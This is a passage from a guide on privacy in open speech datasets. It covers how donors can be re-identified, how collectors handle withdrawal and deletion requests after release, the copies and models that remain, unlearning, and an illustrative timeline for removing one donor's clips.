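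Mistakes in the transcript carry over to the masking. Cui and colleagues warn that speech recognisers do worse on less-studied languages, dialects, children's speech and severe speech disorders, which donation projects often want to record. Transcribing a recording can also mean sending it to another company. Unscripted speech in the Nepali-accented dataset was transcribed with Google's Gemini, whereas Cui and colleagues searched for names with a model on their own computers.

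Name taggers can't reliably detect that "my brother, the only dentist in the village" identifies two people, so a person who speaks the language should listen to every free answer before an open dataset is released and delete doubtful clips. At ten seconds each, 6,382 clips take about 18 hours to hear once, which is manageable for most projects. Speakers need to know about this check beforehand because it means a stranger will hear their private details.

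### Other people, rooms and microphones

Some released recordings contain people other than the speaker. *PROCESS-2* (2026), a dataset for detecting early cognitive impairment, keeps the voices of clinicians and companions who helped during the tests, because they reflect real conditions. But someone who recognises the voice of a patient's wife can easily guess who the patient is. If a television is on in the background, a news bulletin can also date the recording, and a local station can suggest the region.

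Software can also compare the echoes a room leaves in a recording. In tests reported in *EnvId* (2024), software matched speech to the right room 64% to 71% of the time when the recording was made in the middle of the room, depending on the room's shape, and 73% to 85% when it was made in a corner. Compressing the audio lowered the average to between 62% and 65%. Two clips from the same bedroom could therefore be linked even if the speaker used a different voice in each.

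Microphones leave traces in recordings as well. *POLIPHONE* (2024), a dataset for recognising smartphone models from recordings, cites earlier work that did so from passages without speech. Identifying the model narrows the search for a phone, though it doesn't single one out. Mozilla Data Collective states in its privacy policy that a listener can't reasonably link Common Voice clips to "any individual or device". That statement doesn't account for listeners who know the speaker or attackers who use software.

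Cutting the silence from both ends of a clip removes some background sound with little drawback. Noise reduction removes more, but developers need some noisy recordings because people use speech recognition in kitchens and on buses. A collector can keep ordinary noise and delete clips with intelligible background speech. Resynthesising a clip from its transcript removes traces of the room, the microphone and any bystanders, unless the speech recogniser has transcribed the bystanders' words.

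For recordings meant to capture background sound, such as street noise, Tailleur, Lagrange and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Content Privacy in Environmental Sound Recordings using Segment-wise Waveform Reversal*, separate out the speech and reverse short segments of it. A speech recogniser then got 97.9% of the words wrong, while software for identifying other sounds lost only 2.7% of its accuracy. However, reversal hides the words better than the voice, and someone who worked out where each segment began and ended could undo it. Deleting the separated speech would be safer, if listeners can tolerate the gaps.

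## Handling withdrawal and deletion after release

Speakers who agreed to publication may later want their recordings withdrawn, perhaps because a colleague recognised them or they heard about a phone scam that used a cloned voice. The collector has to check that the recordings are of the person asking, find them, delete them from the master copy, publish a new version, tell people who have copies, and decide what to do about models trained on them. None of the three running examples completes all these steps. The GDPR normally gives the collector a month to report back, or three months if the request is complex.

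### Proving whose recordings they are

A request to remove clips from Speech Commands can fail because nothing links the clips to a name. Under the GDPR, a collector that can't tell whose recordings it holds doesn't have to act on a deletion request until the speaker provides enough information to identify their recordings.

A determined speaker could find their own code in Speech Commands by listening to a one-second clip from each of the 2,618 speaker codes, which would take about 45 minutes. The speaker could then read a few of the same words to Google's staff, who would compare the voices by ear. The same search of English Common Voice, at five seconds a clip, would take nearly 140 hours.

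Kyutai keeps donors' email addresses for as long as the dataset is online, so it can match a withdrawal or deletion request to a recording years later. Common Voice can match requests to recordings only for account holders.

Even account holders may struggle to find their recordings in a published release. In *How can i have my own voices?*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, Ardin asked for a copy of their recordings and learned that the dataset doesn't connect clips to usernames. One reply suggested a GDPR request. Another idea was to download the whole dataset and look for the speaker code with the right number of clips. Strangers could also identify donors this way, because Mozilla shows the recording totals of donors who choose to appear on its public leaderboard, and a prolific donor's total may be unique.

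Using voice to verify that a requester is the speaker is risky if the collector accepts any recording as proof. Someone could send a podcast clip of another person, ask for "my" recordings to be deleted, and learn from the reply whether that person took part. The collector should ask the requester to read random sentences live and avoid confirming a match until the check is complete. A withdrawal code is simpler and doesn't require a voice comparison.

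### Deleting the recordings

A donor's voice can be in embeddings, disguised versions, test sets and special bundles as well as the main archive, so the collector has to find all of these. In September 2025, for example, Common Voice released a separate bundle of spontaneous speech, Mozilla Data Collective's *Mozilla Common Voice Spontaneous Speech ASR Shared Task Train/Dev Data* (2025), for a research competition. If a donor's answers are in that bundle, the collector has to delete them there as well as from the main dataset.

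If a server fails and the collector restores last month's backup, any withdrawn clips deleted since then will come back. Staff can prevent this without keeping the recordings by maintaining a private list of deleted file codes and, after every restoration, deleting any files on it.

Kyutai promises to delete a withdrawn voice "as soon as possible" from every open dataset it has released. It names two hosts, Hugging Face and the sound library Freesound. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, so Kyutai would have to erase that history as well as delete the current file. Otherwise, anyone could download the recording from an earlier version.

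Kyutai may also keep a donor's recording and embedding (a voiceprint) after the donor withdraws. Its archive of consent records includes both, which it holds on the ground of legal obligation, and it reserves the right to keep data it needs for such obligations. Proof of consent requires the donor's choices, the time and a file code, but not the voice.

Mozilla treats deleting an account and deleting recordings as separate requests. Donors can delete their profile themselves, but their recordings stay in the database. Mozilla calls these recordings "anonymized" because it has removed their link to the account. Donors who want their recordings removed must fill in a contact form before deleting their profile, while that link still exists. These rules come from an undated support page that uses the project's old web address, though the website's interface text from April 2026 still has a "Delete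 Profile" option. The "Delete my recordings" button is on the recording page, where donors review clips before submitting them.

Mozilla warns that "data integrity issues" may prevent it from honouring every deletion request. It may be worried about changing a test set that researchers have already used to compare systems. That would be inconvenient, but it's a poor reason to keep publishing someone's voice, because a publisher can release a corrected test set and ask researchers to state which one they used.

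Mozilla Data Collective offers people rights to delete data and revoke consent, depending on where they live. But it also claims that listeners can't reasonably link the released clips to anyone. That claim could become an argument for refusing such requests, because the rights don't cover the clips if they aren't personal data.

### Old versions and other people's copies

Mozilla can leave a deleted clip out of the next quarterly version of Common Voice, but removing it from older versions is harder. Since October 2025, Mozilla has invited researchers who need a particular version to ask for it, which suggests that it still has the old archives. To stop distributing a withdrawn clip, Mozilla would have to remove it from every archive that contains it.

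Under the GDPR, a collector who has made data public must take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies that the speaker wants them deleted. Which steps are reasonable depends on cost and the available technology. Mozilla can write to the people on its list of downloaders, but not to someone who got a copy from someone else.

Even if a platform asks users to delete data, it may not be able to make them do so. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) requires users to delete their datasets if the platform closes their account, but only "subject to" the dataset's licence, so users can keep datasets released under CC0. The terms have no rule for a single withdrawn clip.

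Kyutai's acceptable use policy requires users to check regularly for updates so that they notice withdrawals. But this doesn't guarantee that earlier downloaders will comply. A student who downloaded the voices for one project, for example, has little reason to check again.

Removing a dataset from its official page doesn't remove the models and applications people built with it. The old Mozilla Foundation page for Common Voice version 13 on Hugging Face has no data left, but it still has a section for models trained on the dataset and a link to eight applications that use it. Such links at least give a collector a place to start looking for where the recordings were used.

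### Tools for reaching the copies

Collectors can make later withdrawals easier if they plan for them before the first release:

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered versions with a removal list | Users run a script that deletes every listed file from their copy | Users have to fetch the list |
| Expiring access | Permission lasts a year, and renewal requires the newest version | Doesn't fit a permanent licence such as CC0 |
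| Duty to delete | Users agree to delete withdrawn clips within, say, 30 days | Doesn't bind people who got a copy elsewhere |
| Consent record for each clip | Training software checks whether consent is still active before it uses a clip | Developers can skip the check |
| Deletion receipts | Users confirm what they deleted and when, and the collector sends the speaker a summary | A receipt is a statement, not proof |

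Anyone with an old copy of the dataset can use a removal list to find the clips that speakers wanted to hide. Keeping the list secret wouldn't help much, because people can find the missing clips by comparing two versions. The collector can make withdrawals less conspicuous by listing them together with clips removed for poor sound, without giving reasons.

Removal lists work best if people who adapt a dataset keep the original file names. One table of pitch and room sound derived from Common Voice keeps them, so its owner could quickly delete the rows for withdrawn clips. If someone has renamed the clips and converted them to another format, neither their names nor their file hashes will match the list.

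*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a proposal for documenting datasets, includes useful questions to answer in advance: how long the collector may keep the data, whether old versions will stay available, and how users will hear about deletions. In its example, a collection of face photographs, only users who have joined a mailing list hear about changes. Adding every downloader to the list automatically would be better.

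Collectors can also distribute a list of file codes instead of the recordings and let users fetch each clip from the collector's server. Researchers long shared Twitter data this way. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) used tweet ID numbers to re-collect 30 datasets containing more than 147 million tweets. Deleted tweets were no longer available, and the share that survived kept falling as the datasets aged, but the remaining text was still largely representative of the original. With speech, new users would never receive a withdrawn clip, and removals need not ruin a dataset for research, but people who had already fetched the clip would still have it.

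### How long withdrawn data survives

Nobody appears to have measured how long withdrawn recordings remain in copies of speech datasets. The closest evidence is that researchers keep using old versions. Two studies published in 2026, one by Dufour and colleagues and one by Thiombiano and colleagues, both used an old English Common Voice release with less than a quarter as many speakers as version 25.0. A clip deleted only from later releases would have stayed in their data.

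Better evidence comes from image datasets. In 2019, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of camera footage of people on its campus. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes research that found both were still widely available through file-sharing sites and in adapted datasets, and that people had used them hundreds of times months after the withdrawal. Some people adapted the data for new purposes, for example by adding masks to the faces to improve face recognition during the pandemic. Adapted datasets can also lose the warnings that came with the originals, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

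Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. The paper's own search in December 2022 found four. This drop doesn't show that most copies are gone, because the two searches may not be comparable and a search by name would miss renamed or private copies.

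Withdrawn datasets have continued to appear in peer-reviewed papers, partly because withdrawals are poorly communicated. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and that in three of six prominent cases the creators gave no reason. Those cases involved whole datasets and a lot of publicity. The withdrawal of one volunteer's 26 clips would attract much less attention, so copies will probably survive longer unless the collector contacts users directly.

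### Models already trained

The surest way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to delete the recording and retrain the model from scratch. This is expensive for a large model, but developers who train a new version every few months can leave out withdrawn recordings each time. They can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded. Kyutai promises to delete recordings and embeddings after a withdrawal but makes no promise about models trained on them.

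Machine unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on each recording. One unlearning method instead adjusts them to increase the error on the recordings the model should forget. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes this as an efficient approach that doesn't need the rest of the training data, which helps a developer who no longer has it. The paper also proposes a new method for software that recognises emotions, which worked better than other methods of this kind on two collections of emotional speech.

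Increasing the error in speech recognition is unfair to people who ask for their recordings to be deleted, because the software may then understand them less well. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) points out that some earlier methods deliberately made transcription worse for the chosen speakers. Before this paper, no study had shown how to remove traces of a speaker while still transcribing their speech properly. This is difficult because a recogniser's internal representation mixes information about the words and the voice.

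Removing a speaker's recordings from the training data may not stop a speech generator from imitating them, because some generators can imitate any voice from a short sample, even one they weren't trained on. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) therefore proposes a system that blocks imitation when someone uses the generator. The system stores speaker embeddings of people who have opted out. If a user supplies a sample of one of those voices, it alters the generator's internal calculations so that the output no longer sounds like that person. Unlike earlier methods, it needs no further training after each new opt-out request.

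One drawback of the block is that the operator has to keep a voiceprint of everyone who opts out. The block also works only while the operator controls the generator, since anyone running an openly released model on their own computer could remove it. For Kyutai's donors, deleting their voice file from the public collection probably matters more than unlearning, because the file lets users pick that voice from a menu.

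### Can people consent to something they can't fully undo?

Lawyers can argue that consent to open release is invalid under the GDPR, because the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines treat easy withdrawal as a condition of valid consent. A speaker can agree to publication with one click, but the collector can't retrieve copies that strangers have already downloaded. On this view, a collector who can't offer real withdrawal should keep the recordings under controlled access, where every user has a contract and can be told to delete them.

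The opposing argument is that withdrawing consent only stops future use. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The GDPR also requires publishers to inform others about an erasure request, which would be odd if publishing personal data were valid only when the publisher could recover every copy. Kyutai can also point out that it warned donors of the risks before they agreed.

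The disagreement is about whether withdrawal has to cover only what the collector does or also what other people do with their copies. The text of the GDPR better supports the narrower reading, but that reading helps only collectors who can act on a withdrawal themselves. Kyutai, for example, can find a donor's file, delete it and publish an update. A project that can't find the file can't stop distributing it, so the consent it obtained is much easier to challenge. Consent is also much easier to challenge if the project let speakers believe deletion would be complete.

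### A timeline for one request

Suppose the speech laboratory at Northfield University publishes a new version of its dataset every three months, on the same dates as Common Voice. Mozilla's *Common Voice v24.0 Dataset Release Timeline* (2025) lists 5 December as the closing date for contributions and 17 December as the planned publication date. On 8 December, Leila, who has 60 clips in Northfield's current version, 3.0, asks the laboratory to remove them.

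If the laboratory froze removals along with contributions, it would publish her voice again on 17 December and remove it only in the middle of March, more than three months after her request. It should therefore accept removals until the moment of release. The whole process could go like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 December | Leila enters her withdrawal code. The website hashes it, finds her 60 clips and blocks further downloads of version 3.0. |
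| 9 December | Staff delete the clips, transcripts and verification sentences from the master copy and from the files prepared for version 4.0. They add the 60 file codes to the private list for checking backups. |
| 10 December | The laboratory publishes version 3.1 with a removal list, and removes the clips from older versions and their stored history. It emails all 400 people who have downloaded the dataset and asks them to confirm deletion within 14 days. |
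| 17 December | Version 4.0 comes out without Leila's clips. |
| 27 December | The laboratory sends a reminder to the 190 people who haven't replied, and asks the owner of an adapted dataset to delete the matching files. |
| 7 January | Leila collects a receipt from the website by entering her code again. It lists the versions changed, the number of users contacted and the 230 who have confirmed deletion. It also tells her that 170 haven't replied and that the laboratory's current speech recogniser was trained on her voice. |
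| 9 January | The last backup containing her clips expires. |
| March | The laboratory trains its next recogniser without her recordings and takes the old one offline. |
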